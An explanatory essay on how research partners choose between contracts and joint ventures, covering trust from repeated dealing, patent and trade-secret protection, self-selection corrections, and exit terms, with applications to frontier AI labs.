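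Companies might hire familiar drillers for a particular kind of well. Corts and Singh corrected for this with instrumental variables, a method that uses outside factors affecting who works with whom, and the effect became stronger. Their study is therefore some of the best evidence that repeated dealing itself changes the contract, but it provides little evidence about ownership. A fixed-price contract is close to an ordinary market purchase, so these companies moved away from the market end of Williamson's scale as they got to know their drillers, whereas Gulati's partners moved towards it.

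Poppo and Zenger (2002), in *Do Formal Contracts and Relational Governance Function as Substitutes or Complements?*, reached the opposite conclusion about contracts. They surveyed companies that bought information services. Where managers reported more customised contracts, they also reported closer cooperation based on trust and shared norms, and the combination was associated with better results. Poppo and Zenger argue that a contract clarifies what each side expects, while trust helps the partners deal with what the contract leaves out. However, a manager who is pleased with a supplier may describe both the contract and the relationship favourably.

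Ryall and Sampson's contracts help to separate the two effects of repeated dealing. They scored each contract on six kinds of detail:

- technical specifications
- a deadline for each stage
- the number of employees each side would contribute
- the names of particular people who would manage or do the work
- the technologies each side would bring
- ownership rights over specific technologies

Partners with past alliances wrote more detailed contracts, while partners with another alliance still running wrote less detailed ones. Counting past and current alliances together hid this difference and made it seem that pairs with more alliances wrote less detailed contracts.

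Partners learn from a finished alliance what can go wrong and how to describe it, so a careful contract is easier for them to write. Partners in an ongoing alliance each have something to lose, so they can leave more out of the contract. Firms with more alliances of any kind also wrote more detailed contracts, which again suggests learning. The sample is small, though, and only 14 of the 52 contracts were between firms that had allied before.

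*Repeated Interactions and Endogenous Contractual Incompleteness. Experimental Evidence* reports a laboratory experiment in which players decided in each round how complete to make their contract. Beuve and Desrieux varied the chance that the game would continue, and found that past dealings influenced the players' choices more than the prospect of future ones. A firm with $48 million at stake may think harder about the future than a player in a laboratory.

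Trust can improve contracts and still replace equity, because a better contract leaves less for a joint board to do. In the threshold model, each unit of hazard cost $4 million under a contract. Suppose past dealings reduce that to $3 million. The hazard above which a joint venture is cheaper then rises from 4 to 6.7. For a project with a hazard of 6, a contract would now cost $18 million, compared with $19 million for a joint venture.

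But practice may make a joint venture cheaper too. If the partners can reuse an old shareholder agreement and the fixed cost falls from $10 million to $5 million, the joint venture costs $14 million and is the better choice again. Repeated dealing can therefore make joint ventures either more or less common.

### What else could explain Gulati's result

Partners that have worked together before may choose different projects from those that new partners choose. A second project often builds on the first, so the partners can specify it more easily and a contract might be enough. That would produce Gulati's result even if they trusted each other no more than before.

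The bias can also go the other way. Ryall and Sampson suggest that firms may be more willing to attempt broad, uncertain research with a partner they know. Such research is harder to control by contract. If trust makes a joint venture less necessary for any given project but also leads partners to attempt riskier ones, the two effects could cancel out, producing an estimate like Sampson's 0.014. She controlled for how ambitious each project was, but only in three broad categories. Because firms choose their structures for reasons that also affect the results, it is similarly hard to tell whether the choice of structure improves those results.

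Equity may also have produced the trust. Suppose the laser firm and the chip firm form their switch company, watch each other through its board for five years, and then sign a simple contract to develop a sensor. A researcher counting past alliances would classify them as a familiar pair that no longer needs equity. But without those years on the board, they might not have learned to trust each other. And if the switch company still exists, each firm's half of it is still a hostage that the firm could lose by cheating on the sensor project. To rule out both explanations, the researcher would have to know whether the earlier alliances involved equity and whether they had ended.

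Finally, partners that fall out rarely ally again, so the pairs with a long history are the ones that got along. A shared history can therefore help a firm judge whom to trust, but the firm can't expect to make an unreliable partner reliable by doing three small projects with it. Some long relationships are also troubled. *Working Together and Working It Out*, which draws on 102 contract disputes handled by one European law firm, argues that earlier conflicts can undermine the trust that comes from familiarity and make it harder to settle the next dispute privately.

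### When the restraint gives way

Trust built on small projects may not hold when a partner could gain much more by cheating. If demand for optical switches rises sharply and the chip firm could now gain $100 million by stealing the laser know-how, the $48 million value of future cooperation won't be enough to deter it. Its yearly profit from the relationship would have to rise from $8 million to almost $17 million to match that gain. Five projects without cheating, when there was little to steal, are also weak evidence of how the chip firm would behave with $100 million at stake.

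A race that one firm can win is worse for trust, because it raises the gain from cheating and makes the cooperation likely to end sooner. If there is a 30 percent chance each year that someone wins and the cooperation ends, the chip firm's future profits from it are worth only $16 million. A winner that no longer needs partners also has little reason to care what they think of it. Rival AI labs that expect one of them to pull decisively ahead would face the same problem, however well their dealings have gone so far.

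Trust can also be lost when the people who built it leave. Gulati and colleagues write that it often rests on attachments between the individuals who represent each firm, some of whom would refuse to cheat even if it were profitable, because it would violate their principles. If the chip firm's project leader resigns, the laser firm has to start again with a successor it knows nothing about. Even a leader who stays may care only about results during her own time in the job. If each year she has a 60 percent chance of keeping the job and the relationship has a 90 percent chance of surviving, future cooperation worth $48 million to her firm is worth less than $9 million to her.

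## How the strength of intellectual property protection changes the choice

A patent that courts will enforce still protects the laser firm after the chip firm's trusted project leader resigns. Economists who follow Williamson therefore expect research partners to rely on contracts where the law protects knowledge well, and to prefer joint ownership where it doesn't.

In the threshold model, poor legal protection raises *a*, the cost of each unit of hazard under a contract. If *a* alone rises, from $4 million to $6 million, the hazard above which a joint venture is cheaper falls from 4 to 2.2. But the owners of a joint venture also need courts, for instance when one of them ignores a board vote. If poor courts also raise *b*, the cost of each unit of hazard in the venture, from $1.5 million to $3.5 million, the threshold returns to 4. So weak protection favors joint ventures only if it raises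 *a* more than *b*. That is plausible, since owners can inspect the accounts and settle many disputes at the board. But a foreign firm may find its shares in a local company as hard to defend as its patents.

### What each right lets a firm prove

Suppose the laser firm thinks that one of the chip firm's own products uses its ideas. Under American law, its chances in court depend on which right covers them:

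| Right | What the laser firm must prove | Main defence | Money it can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent | The product falls within the patent's claims | The patent is invalid or doesn't cover the product | At least a reasonable royalty |
| Copyright | The chip firm copied its code, text or drawings | Independent creation, or copying only the idea | Its losses and the copier's profits, or in some cases a sum set by the court within legal limits |
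| Trade secret | The information was secret, and the chip firm obtained or used it improperly | Independent discovery, or taking apart a product it bought | Its losses and the other firm's gains, or a royalty |

A court can also order the chip firm to stop, whichever right it has violated.

A patent largely solves the laser firm's problem of proof, because the firm rarely has to show where the chip designers got the idea. But the firm has to publish the invention, and the patent won't cover what it learned from the mountings that failed. Copyright protects even less, since a designer can read the drawings and use the idea without copying them. Trade-secret law can cover the lessons from the failed mountings, but the laser firm would again have to prove where the chip firm learned them.

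### Scoring a country's patent law

To test the prediction, researchers need a way to compare countries. Many use an index from Ginarte and Park (1997), in *Determinants of Patent Rights*, which covered 110 countries from 1960 to 1990. Park (2008), in *International patent protection*, extended it to 122 countries and to 2005. A country can earn up to one point in each of five categories:

- Coverage: an eighth of a point for each of eight kinds of invention that a firm can patent, such as drugs, chemicals and software.
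- Treaties: a fifth of a point for each of five international agreements the country has signed.
- Duration: a full point for 20 years from the application (or 17 from the grant), and proportionally less for a shorter term.
- Enforcement: a third of a point each for court orders that stop an infringer before trial, liability for contributing to someone else's infringement, and rules that shift the burden of proof to the accused firm.
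- Restrictions: a third of a point each for the absence of three limits on owners, which are a duty to use the invention, compulsory licensing and revocation.

In 2005 the United States scored 4.88 out of 5, the average country 3.34 and Burma 0.20.

Every category counts equally toward a country's score, whatever the industry. A country gains 0.4 points for signing the treaties on plant varieties and on deposits of microorganisms. It gains less for letting courts stop an infringer before trial, though only that measure would help the laser firm. In all five income groups that Park compared, signing treaties contributed more than any other category to the rise in scores between 1990 and 2005.

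Park describes the Ginarte–Park index as a measure of the strength of patent protection, not the quality of patent systems. It covers what the law provides, but not how long a case takes or whether the judge is honest, and it leaves out copyright and trade secrets. China's score rose from 2.12 in 1995 to 4.08 in 2005, slightly above New Zealand's 4.01, but few laser makers would have thought a patent was as easy to defend in China as in New Zealand. A later index measures how well patent systems work in 49 countries. The University of Liverpool's *New index measures the effectiveness of the patent systems of 49 countries* warns that firms may find legal protection readily available but enforcement inadequate.

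It may also be less useful for explaining recent alliances than older ones, because patent laws became more alike after the TRIPS agreement of 1995 set minimum standards for members of the World Trade Organization. The standard deviation of the scores fell from 42 percent of the average in 1995 to 27 percent in 2005.

### Joint ventures where protection is weak

In *Institutional environment and the mechanisms of governance*, Oxley (1999) tested the prediction on alliances and found that joint ventures were more common where intellectual property protection was weak. García-Canal and colleagues report that the features of the project also mattered, as they had in Oxley's 1997 study.

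Oxley's book *Governance of International Strategic Alliances* (2013) separates the two influences. Using a database of more than 9,000 agreements, she first compared alliances between American firms to see how the projects' features affected the choice when the partners came from the same country. She then examined alliances between firms of different nationalities. In the first step, the firms' characteristics made no significant difference, which supports Williamson's view that firms choose a structure to suit the project. However, she limited this analysis to alliances that mainly used existing technology, so it is better evidence about transferring a laser design than about developing a new one together.

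Hagedoorn, Cloodt and van Kranenburg (2004) studied joint research in *Intellectual property rights and the governance of international R&D partnerships*. They also found that firms chose joint ventures over contracts when protection was less secure. But international joint ventures were less common in industries where technology changed quickly. Perhaps it isn't worth forming a company to protect know-how that will be obsolete in two years, or the company would take too long to set up. AI is changing quickly enough for both reasons to apply.

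Among Sampson's 464 telecommunications alliances, joint ventures were somewhat more common where patent protection was weaker. Sampson gave each alliance the lowest patent score among its partners' home countries, which makes sense if knowledge is only as safe as it is in the least protective country it reaches. These scores ranged from 1.12 to 4.52. Their correlation with the choice of a joint venture was −0.184, so the scores alone accounted for only about 3 percent of the variation in that choice.

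The effect looks larger in her statistical model, which also accounts for other features of the alliances. An alliance with the average 14 percent chance of being a joint venture would have a chance of about 24 percent if its weakest score were one point lower. But half of the alliances had a weakest score of at least 4.24, so this estimate depends heavily on the minority with a partner from a country with much weaker patent law.

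### Patents or courts?

Countries with strong patent laws also tend to have good courts, and Sampson's results suggest that the courts may matter more. When she added measures of judicial efficiency, the rule of law, corruption and cultural distance to her analysis, the estimated effect of patent law fell by about four-fifths and was no longer statistically significant. A one-point drop in the patent score then raised the chance of a joint venture only from 14 to about 16 percent. Sampson suggests that the patent score may have reflected the general strength of the legal system.

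The new estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of patents, though. Within its margin of error, the same one-point drop could lower the chance to about 9 percent or raise it to about 24 percent, as in the simpler model.

The result for corruption, one of the added measures, is also puzzling. Sampson concludes that corruption pushes firms towards joint ventures, because joint ventures were more common where the corruption score was higher. But the average score was 8.5 on a scale that reached 10, even though most of the firms came from the United States, Japan and Europe. Countries with higher scores also had better courts. A high score therefore probably means little corruption, in which case her estimate shows the opposite of what she concludes. Several of these measures are closely correlated, so a model can easily estimate the wrong sign for one of them. It seems safe to conclude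 that the legal environment as a whole matters, but this model can't reliably separate the effects of its parts.

Rules on foreign ownership could also produce more joint ventures in countries with weak patents. If a government requires foreign investors to take a local partner, a firm that would prefer its own subsidiary forms a joint venture instead, even if it does not fear leaks. Contractor (1990), in *Ownership Patterns of U.S. Joint Ventures Abroad*, found that as governments began to relax such restrictions in the 1980s, the share of American firms' foreign affiliates in which they held half the equity or less fell slightly. The small fall suggests that these rules were only part of the explanation, although firms may also have been slow to rearrange existing ventures. Hagedoorn and colleagues acknowledge that taxes, subsidies and government protection may matter too.

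Distance is a less convincing alternative explanation. Van Kranenburg, Hagedoorn and Lorenz-Orlean (2014) found in *Distance costs and the degree of inter-partner involvement* that partners far from each other preferred close cooperation without equity. So if countries with weak protection also tend to be farther away, distance should make the effect of weak protection look smaller than it is.

The same study found that equity was more likely when the partners' home countries differed more in how well they protected intellectual property. This differs from Sampson's measure. By Park's 2005 scores, an American–Indian alliance and a Mexican–Indian one have the same weakest score, India's 3.76, but the gap between the partners' scores is 1.12 points in the first and 0.12 in the second. Perhaps equity appeals most to a firm that is used to strong protection at home and would have to do without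 it abroad. But Ginarte and Park found that more developed economies tend to protect patents more strongly, so a large gap may also just mean that one firm is from a rich country and the other from a poor one.

Outright purchases seem to follow a different pattern. Bazel-Shoham, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *IP Protection and Ownership in Cross-Border Acquisitions*, studied 7,238 foreign acquisitions by American multinationals and found that they invested more where intellectual property protection was strong. We might expect the reverse if firms used ownership only as a substitute for legal protection, but they can also respond to weak protection by staying away or by keeping their best technology at home. *IFC Discussion Paper Number 19*, which draws on a survey of 100 major American manufacturers begun in 1991, found that the strength of a country's protection substantially affected the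 kinds of technology that many of them transferred there.

This makes the alliance results harder to interpret. If the laser firm takes only its ten-year-old designs to a country with weak patents, it has little to lose and can rely on a contract. A researcher will then see a firm using a contract despite weak patent protection, and will underestimate how much that protection would affect the choice if the firm took its newest laser.

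### Secrets that patents hardly cover

The value of good patent law also depends on the industry. *Who is My Partner and How Do We Dance* (Al-Laham, Amburgey and Baden-Fuller, 2010) cites earlier surveys which found that patents do much to protect the returns from innovation in drugs and biotechnology, but little or nothing in semiconductors and communication equipment. Even excellent patent law would therefore have left much of the know-how of Sampson's telecommunications firms exposed, which may be why the general quality of the legal system seemed to matter more to them.

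Frontier AI labs are in a similar position. Their most valuable knowledge includes their training methods and their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. To patent a training method, a lab would have to publish it. Copyright doesn't cover model architecture or training methods, according to Mondaq's *Can You Keep an AI Secret*, and content produced solely by AI doesn't qualify for it. A lab that lets AI write its code therefore has another reason to rely on secrecy. *The Pros And Cons Of Protecting AI As Trade Secrets* (Maisel and Stewart, 2024) describes trade secrets as the de facto way to protect valuable information about AI.

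Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* explains that under the American statute, a trade secret must be valuable because others don't know it and can't readily find it out, and its owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. A lab that shares a secret carelessly with one partner can therefore lose legal protection for it against everyone.

Before sharing anything, the lab has to decide exactly what is secret. The Federal Bar Council Quarterly (2025) advises owners to first define which parts of a model they want to protect, such as the data, the algorithm or the fine-tuning process. In 2026 xAI asked a court to block a California law on disclosing training data. EACCNY, a European-American chamber of commerce in New York, reports that the court refused a preliminary injunction, in part because xAI had described its secrets too generally and hadn't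 shown how its datasets or methods differed from its competitors'.

Such a precise description may itself reveal the method, so two labs could each deposit a dated list with an outside lawyer, who would open it only if the labs had a dispute. The list would also help a lab show later what it knew before the project began.

The lab then has to control who learns the secret. According to Chambers' legal guide *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), courts have looked for confidentiality agreements, digital and physical security, access only for people who need it, staff training, labels on documents and a duty to return materials. The guide's chapter on Massachusetts (Gershenson and Pope, 2026) describes a claim that failed because the agreement no longer limited how the defendant could use the information. A two-year research contract should therefore impose a duty of secrecy that lasts well beyond the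 two years and covers every contractor who gets access.

Even a careful lab may not be able to prove misuse. Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models* notes how hard it is to trace data once training has converted it into weights. This helps keep the data secret, but it also helps a partner hide that it trained its own model on another lab's confidential data. A claimant also needs enough evidence to get past the first stage of a lawsuit. Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler's Analysis of Legal Gray Areas* reports that a federal judge dismissed xAI's trade-secret suit against OpenAI in June 2026 without letting xAI amend it. Apple filed its own trade-secret suit against OpenAI the following month.

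The patent index isn't enough to decide whether two American labs need a joint venture, because it covers neither trade secrets nor the difficulty of detecting their misuse. The United States scores close to the maximum, which by itself would suggest that the labs hardly need one. Even with a joint venture, the labs would have to meet the requirements of trade-secret law. The venture's employees would have to sign their own confidentiality agreements, which would have to remain binding after the labs dissolved the company.

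## Does the right structure improve results? The problem of self-selection

Studies of patents, trust and project features show which structure firms chose, but not whether the choice improved their results. Two labs considering a joint company would want to know whether it would make their research more successful. They could compare the results of past joint ventures with those of past contracts, but the comparison may mislead them because firms choose a structure for reasons that also affect the results, a problem economists call self-selection.

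### How a good structure can look bad

Suppose someone scores 200 research projects from 0 to 100. Half are easy, and these average 80 under a contract and 60 in a joint venture, where the board slows them down. The other half are hard. They average 20 under a contract, where the partners keep back their best people, and 40 in a joint venture. Most firms know which kind of project they have and choose accordingly:

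| Projects | Under a contract | Average score | In a joint venture | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90 | 80 | 10 | 60 |
| Hard | 20 | 20 | 80 | 40 |
| All | 110 | 69 | 90 | 42 |

Joint ventures score 27 points lower on average than contracts, but only because firms use them for most of the hard projects. Neither form is better overall, since the 200 projects would average 50 if they all used the same form, whichever it was. A researcher who can't tell easy projects from hard ones might advise every firm to use a contract, and a firm with a hard project that took this advice would halve its expected score.

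Choosing the right form for each project does help. The 200 projects average 57, and would average 60 if the 30 firms that chose the wrong form had chosen the right one. But researchers need those 30 firms, because if no firm ever put an easy project into a joint venture, they could not observe how such a project turns out.

In *Transaction costs, mistakes, and performance* (1993), Scott Masten brought this problem to research on Williamson's theory. As Sampson explains Masten's point, a simple comparison mixes the effect of the form with the effects of whatever led the firm to choose it.

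*Accounting for Endogeneity When Assessing Strategy Performance* (Shaver, 1998) shows that self-selection can change an empirical result. Foreign firms can enter a country by building a new business or buying an existing one, and the new businesses seemed more likely to survive. Once Shaver corrected for self-selection, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

### Comparing similar projects

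If researchers can see what makes a project hard, they can compare contracts with joint ventures separately for easy and hard projects. This gives the right answer in the example, where contracts do 20 points better than joint ventures on easy projects and 20 points worse on hard ones.

But real projects differ in many ways. With 13 yes-or-no features there are 2¹³, or 8,192, possible combinations, and in a sample of a few hundred alliances, most combinations would contain none. In 1983 the statisticians Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin showed that researchers can instead use a single number, the propensity score, which here is the chance that a project with given features ends up in a joint venture. It would be 10 percent for the easy projects in the example and 80 percent for the hard ones. A researcher estimates the score for every project, then compares contracts and joint ventures with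 similar scores.

The method works only if some joint ventures have scores similar to those of some contracts, and only if the researcher has recorded every feature that affects both the choice and the result. Suppose the laser firm knows that its best engineer is about to leave. It may want a joint venture so that it can rely more on the chip firm's people, and the project will probably suffer whichever form the firms choose. A researcher who doesn't know about the engineer will blame the joint venture for the poor result.

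### Correcting for hidden reasons

The economist James Heckman proposed a method in the 1970s for cases like this. It has two stages. The first estimates how firms choose. A firm forms a joint venture if

*γz + u > 0*,

where *z* stands for the features a researcher can see, *γ* for their weights, and *u* for the firm's hidden reasons. The second stage estimates the result,

*y = βx + e*,

where *x* stands for visible influences on the result and *e* for hidden ones. The departing engineer is part of both *u* and *e*. Among projects in joint ventures, *e* will therefore not average zero, and an ordinary regression will give a biased answer.

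Heckman assumed that *u* and *e* together follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The average of *e* among joint ventures is then *θλ*, where *θ* reflects how closely the two sets of hidden reasons are related, and

*λ = φ(γz) / Φ(γz)*.

*φ* is the height of the bell curve at *γz*, and *Φ* is the area under the curve to the left of *γz*, which equals the predicted chance of a joint venture. Economists call *λ* the inverse Mills ratio. For contracts, the corresponding term is *−φ(γz) / (1 − Φ(γz))*. The researcher calculates the term for each project from the first stage and adds it to the second-stage regression, which estimates *θ* along with the other coefficients.

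| Predicted chance of a joint venture | Term if the firm forms one | Term if it uses a contract |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.75 | −0.19 |
| 50% | 0.80 | −0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | −1.75 |

When a firm forms a joint venture, the correction is larger the less likely that choice was given the project's visible features. If those features gave only a 10 percent chance of a joint venture, the firm probably had strong hidden reasons for forming one, whereas at 90 percent it didn't need much of a hidden reason.

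### Why the choice needs an outside push

The correction, *λ*, is calculated from features that may also affect the result directly. If *z* and *x* are identical, the regression can separate *λ* from those features only because *λ* follows a curve. The shape of that curve comes from the assumption that *u* and *e* are normally distributed, which researchers can't check directly because they can't observe either one. The estimate is more reliable when the researcher has a variable that affects the choice and affects the result only through that choice.

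Suppose the 200 projects in the example are in a region that charges a high fee to register a joint company. A neighbouring region has the same mix of projects but charges no fee, so the 20 hard projects that would otherwise use contracts form joint ventures there. The average score is 57 in the first region and 59 in the second, where the share of joint ventures is 10 percentage points higher. Each project that switched must therefore have gained 2 / 0.10, or 20 points, which is what a joint venture adds to a hard project. The researcher can calculate this without knowing which projects are hard.

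This works only if the fee affects the scores in no other way. If the second region also subsidises research, and the subsidy adds one point to every project there, the gap between the regions becomes three points. The researcher would conclude that a joint venture adds 30 points. The method also measures the gain only for projects that switched, so it wouldn't show that a joint venture lowers an easy project's score by 20 points.

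Many researchers have used Heckman's correction without such a variable. Wolfolds and Siegel (2019), in *Misaccounting for endogeneity*, examined 165 relevant papers published between 1995 and 2016 in leading journals on strategy and organisations, and only 54 claimed to have one. They also ran simulations in which they knew the true answer. When the hidden influences didn't follow the normal distribution, corrected estimates made without a valid variable were often less reliable than an ordinary regression that ignored self-selection.

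### What the wrong structure cost in telecommunications

Few studies have tried to measure what firms gain by choosing the right form. According to Russo (1992), only one earlier study, by Masten, James Meehan and Edward Snyder, had compared the costs of organising work inside and outside a firm. The post *Does Performance Cause Organizational Form?* (2008), on the blog Organizations and Markets, argued that economists had learned remarkably little about these gains since then.

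Sampson's *The Cost of Misaligned Governance in R&D Alliances* is one of the more thorough attempts to test this. It uses the same 464 telecommunications alliances, 65 of them joint ventures, as her findings on repeated dealing and patent law. She measured each partner's inventiveness by its patents over the four years after the alliance began, giving more weight to those that later patents cited more often.

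She first estimated the chance that each alliance would be a joint venture, from features such as the number of partners, the breadth of the research and the quality of the courts in the partners' countries. She used this chance to estimate the hazard, reasoning that if firms tend to form joint ventures when a partner is hard to control, an alliance with a high predicted chance is probably hazardous. An alliance that used a contract despite a high chance had too little protection, while one that formed a joint venture despite a low chance had too much bureaucracy.

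Next she estimated how each firm's patents depended on features of the firm and the alliance, separately for contracts and joint ventures, with Heckman's correction in both. She could then predict how many patents a typical firm that had chosen the "wrong" form would have had under the other. She did this twice. The stricter version counted a chance below 40 percent as low hazard and one above 60 percent as high, and left out the alliances in between. The looser version divided all the alliances at 50 percent.

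| | Patents under a contract | Patents in a joint venture | Gain from the right form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low hazard, stricter version | 107 | 26 | 307% |
| High hazard, stricter version | 109 | 113 | 4% |
| Low hazard, looser version | 107 | 32 | 231% |
| High hazard, looser version | 111 | 124 | 12% |

Sampson reports that the right form improved the benefits of collaboration by 138 percent, the simple average of the four percentages in the last column. Elsewhere she gives 61 or 62 percent, which comes from adding the two groups together. In the stricter version, firms with the right form have 220 patents (107 + 113) and firms with the wrong form have 135 (26 + 109). Of the 85 extra patents, 81 come from low-hazard firms that would have done better with a contract.

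The averages therefore combine two very different results. An unnecessary joint venture reduced a firm's expected patents by about three-quarters, while an overly loose contract barely reduced them. Sampson gives no margin of error for these predictions, but the difference between 109 and 113 is too small to show that hazardous projects do better in a joint venture.

Sampson suggests several reasons for the imbalance. Bureaucracy may do more harm to research than an opportunistic partner does. Firms may also protect themselves in ways the contract doesn't mention, for instance by each taking separate stages of the work. Or they may accept some leakage because a contract lets them decide faster, which matters to a firm that is losing customers.

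In her separate estimates for joint ventures, firms in ventures with more than two partners had 79 percent fewer patents than firms in two-party ventures, other things equal, although the margin of error runs from about 31 to 93 percent. Under contracts, extra partners made no significant difference. Broad, ambitious research also went with fewer patents in joint ventures but not under contracts. Yet having many partners and broad aims made firms more likely to form a joint venture. If several AI labs wanted to do safety research together, these estimates would favour a contract, even though the usual signs of hazard would favour a joint company.

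### Doubts about the patents

Sampson couldn't tell which patents came from which alliance, so she counted all the patents of each company and its subsidiaries. The typical firm had a weighted count of 13 over the four years, but one had 6,420. For a firm that large, a single alliance would hardly show in the total. One firm took part in 62 of the research alliances, and its patents enter the model again for each one. Sampson controlled for each firm's earlier patents and adjusted her margins of error for firms that appear more than once, but neither step isolates what a particular alliance produced.

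Some of the joint ventures' own inventions may be missing from Sampson's data. She would have missed patents owned by a venture itself unless her company directory listed the venture as a subsidiary of one of its parents. Her patent data also end in 1997, and patents usually take a year or more to issue, so the data omit most inventions from the last part of the four-year period for an alliance that began in 1993. If joint ventures take longer to set up or attempt longer projects, as Sampson thinks possible, both gaps would make them look less inventive than they are.

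Patents are a particularly poor measure of leakage. Suppose the chip firm uses what it learned about lasers to patent an improvement of its own. The laser firm has lost something valuable, but the chip firm's patent count goes up, so the theft would count as a success for the contract in the study. Sampson notes that she measured lost innovation, not lost profit. She found that bureaucracy reduces innovation more than opportunism does, but the laser firm can't use that finding to estimate how much money a leak would cost it.

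### Doubts about the mistakes

Sampson counts an alliance as a "mistake" if its form is unusual for an alliance with its features. This makes sense only if most firms choose well and her model captures their reasons. But she estimates that narrow research projects were more likely to be joint ventures than moderately ambitious ones, although narrow projects should be easier to control by contract. Her measure therefore rates the narrow projects as more hazardous. She suggests they may be complicated in other ways, since more of them crossed national borders.

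The cut-offs are also high for a sample in which only 14 percent of alliances were joint ventures. An alliance with a 30 percent chance of being one, about twice the average, still counts as low hazard. The model predicted the form of 86 percent of the alliances correctly, which is no better than guessing "contract" every time. It probably gave very few alliances a high chance of being a joint venture, so the high-hazard results rest on few firms and most of the 65 real joint ventures count as mistakes.

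Mayer and Salomon (2006) offer another reason for firms with similar hazards to choose differently. A firm's technological capabilities affect how exposed it is to a partner. If the chip firm can test a laser itself and notice shoddy work within a day, it may need only a contract where a less capable firm would need a board. Both firms may be choosing correctly, but a researcher who can't observe this difference in ability will conclude that one of them chose the wrong form.

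Heckman's correction for such hidden differences is weakly supported here. Sampson's first stage includes several variables that her second leaves out, such as the quality of the courts, the strength of patent law and whether the partners also manufactured together. None of them clearly affects only the choice of structure. Patent law could well change how often firms patent, and partners that manufacture together may discover improvements in the factory. Sampson's estimates hardly changed when she put all of these variables into both stages, but no variable then appears only in the first stage, so the correction depends entirely on the assumption that unmeasured factors follow a bell curve.

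The correction also has a large effect on the results for joint ventures. By her estimates, if the predicted chance of a joint venture falls from 50 to 10 percent and nothing else changes, a firm that forms one anyway can expect 86 percent fewer patents. Much of the apparent harm from unnecessary bureaucracy may therefore come from the correction term. She also seems to have used the joint-venture formula for contracts. Her correction term is never below 0.47, while the contract formula would give about 0.26, ignoring the sign, for an alliance with an average chance of being a joint venture.

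Causation may also run from a firm's performance to its form of governance, as in a model that Organizations and Markets discusses. A firm with few good ideas might, for example, accept a slow joint venture with a stronger partner because nobody offers it anything better. It would then have few patents because it had few ideas, and a contract wouldn't have helped.

### Better methods, but little new evidence

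Sampson later studied 463 alliances in the same industry (*R&D Alliances and Firm Performance*) and found that they contributed most to innovation when the partners' technologies were moderately different. When the technologies were very different, firms gained more from joint ventures than from contracts. This fits poorly with her smaller study of domestic alliances, in which the most different partners tended to use contracts, apparently because they had little to fear from each other. If a joint venture helps such partners, it may do so by helping them understand each other. However, the later study uses the same industry and measure of success as her work on misalignment, so it is hardly an independent test of those findings.

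The meta-analysis of 143 studies described earlier also concluded that firms perform better when the structure suits the transaction. Combining many studies reduces the effect of chance but doesn't remove the bias from self-selection. If firms with capable managers tend both to choose suitable structures and to do well for other reasons, each study will overstate the gain, and so will their average.

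Wolfolds and Siegel recommend using several methods that rely on different assumptions and checking whether the results agree. They do this for Shaver's question of whether foreign firms do better to build a business or buy one. A researcher could study alliances the same way, using propensity scores, Heckman's correction and an outside variable such as a registration fee. If all three methods showed that joint ventures help hazardous projects, it would be harder to attribute the result to any one assumption.

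Records of which form firms chose can also be wrong. Sampson's data came partly from news reports at the start of each alliance, without later updates. If reporters had mislabeled 5 percent of the contracts as joint ventures, about 20 of her 65 joint ventures would really be contracts. Chrysanthou (2025) developed a method for yes-or-no choices that corrects for self-selection and such errors at the same time. The method isn't specific to alliances, and it still relies on assumptions about how the hidden influences are distributed.

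A change in the law would give stronger evidence if it made joint companies cheaper in some places and did not otherwise affect research. But researchers would need a very large sample. In the registration fee example, the two regions' average scores differed by only two points. If individual projects' scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, a study would need about 2,500 projects in each region to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. The total of about 5,000 is more than ten times the number of alliances in Sampson's sample.

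## Exit, buyout and dissolution terms in joint ventures

The laser firm and the chip firm will part one day, whether or not their switch succeeds, and the exit terms affect how they behave from the start. Suppose again that their joint venture is worth $100 million and that the chip firm could gain $40 million by misusing the laser know-how. The chip firm's $50 million half restrains it only while it can't get the money out. If the agreement lets it sell its half to the laser firm at full value whenever it likes, it can collect the $50 million and then misuse the know-how.

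The firms could agree that a partner that leaves early must sell its half at a discount. To deter the chip firm, the discount would have to be at least $40 million, so it would get no more than $10 million for its half. But an honest chip firm would face the same discount. If the laser firm refused to approve the next budget without a larger share of the profits, the chip firm would do better to concede anything up to $40 million than to leave. One compromise is a discount that shrinks every year, since stealing the know-how becomes less profitable as it ages and a smaller penalty is enough to deter it.

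### How ventures end

*The impact of joint venture status on the longevity of Japanese stakes* (1998) cites several prominent studies in which a third to two-thirds of international joint ventures broke up. It warns that the meaning of these figures is unclear, partly because all foreign affiliates, including those with a single owner, face ordinary business risks.

Many joint ventures also end in a sale rather than in failure. *Efficient Partnership Dissolution under Buy-Sell Clauses* (De Frutos and Kittsteiner, 2006) cites a sample of 193 American ventures with two parents. Between 1985 and 2000, one partner bought out the other in 32 percent of them, and the owners liquidated the venture or sold it to a third party in another 20 percent.

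Kogut studied 92 manufacturing ventures in the United States and analysed buyouts and dissolutions separately. *Joint Ventures and the Option to Expand and Acquire* treats a venture as a real option: each partner pays for half of a small company, and if the market turns out well, one buys the other's half. Unexpected growth in the product market did make these buyouts more likely. In his article for Chief Executive, Kogut adds that they were also more likely in industries with few competitors.

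Joint ventures were less likely to dissolve when the partners had other agreements with each other that a break-up would have put at risk. Kogut (1989), in *The Stability of Joint Ventures*, argues that rivalry in the partners' industry can offset the effect of these ties. *When Competition Eclipses Cooperation* found that electronics ventures were significantly less likely to survive when the partners competed outside the venture. The failure rate rose to a peak in the middle years and then fell. Frontier AI labs compete in almost everything they sell, so a joint company between them would need good exit terms more than most joint ventures do.

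### Selling to an outsider

A lock-up clause bars the partners from selling their shares for a period, such as the first three years, so the laser firm knows that the chip firm won't leave as soon as it understands the furnaces. The lock-up should last beyond the stage when the engineers share the most know-how, but a longer one also gives each firm more time to hold up the other.

After the lock-up, the chip firm may find an outside buyer. A right of first refusal lets the laser firm buy the shares on the terms the outsider has offered, which can keep a rival laser maker out of the venture. The right also discourages outside buyers, because one that spends $1 million studying the venture and then offers $50 million will get the shares only if the laser firm, which knows the venture better, thinks they are worth less.

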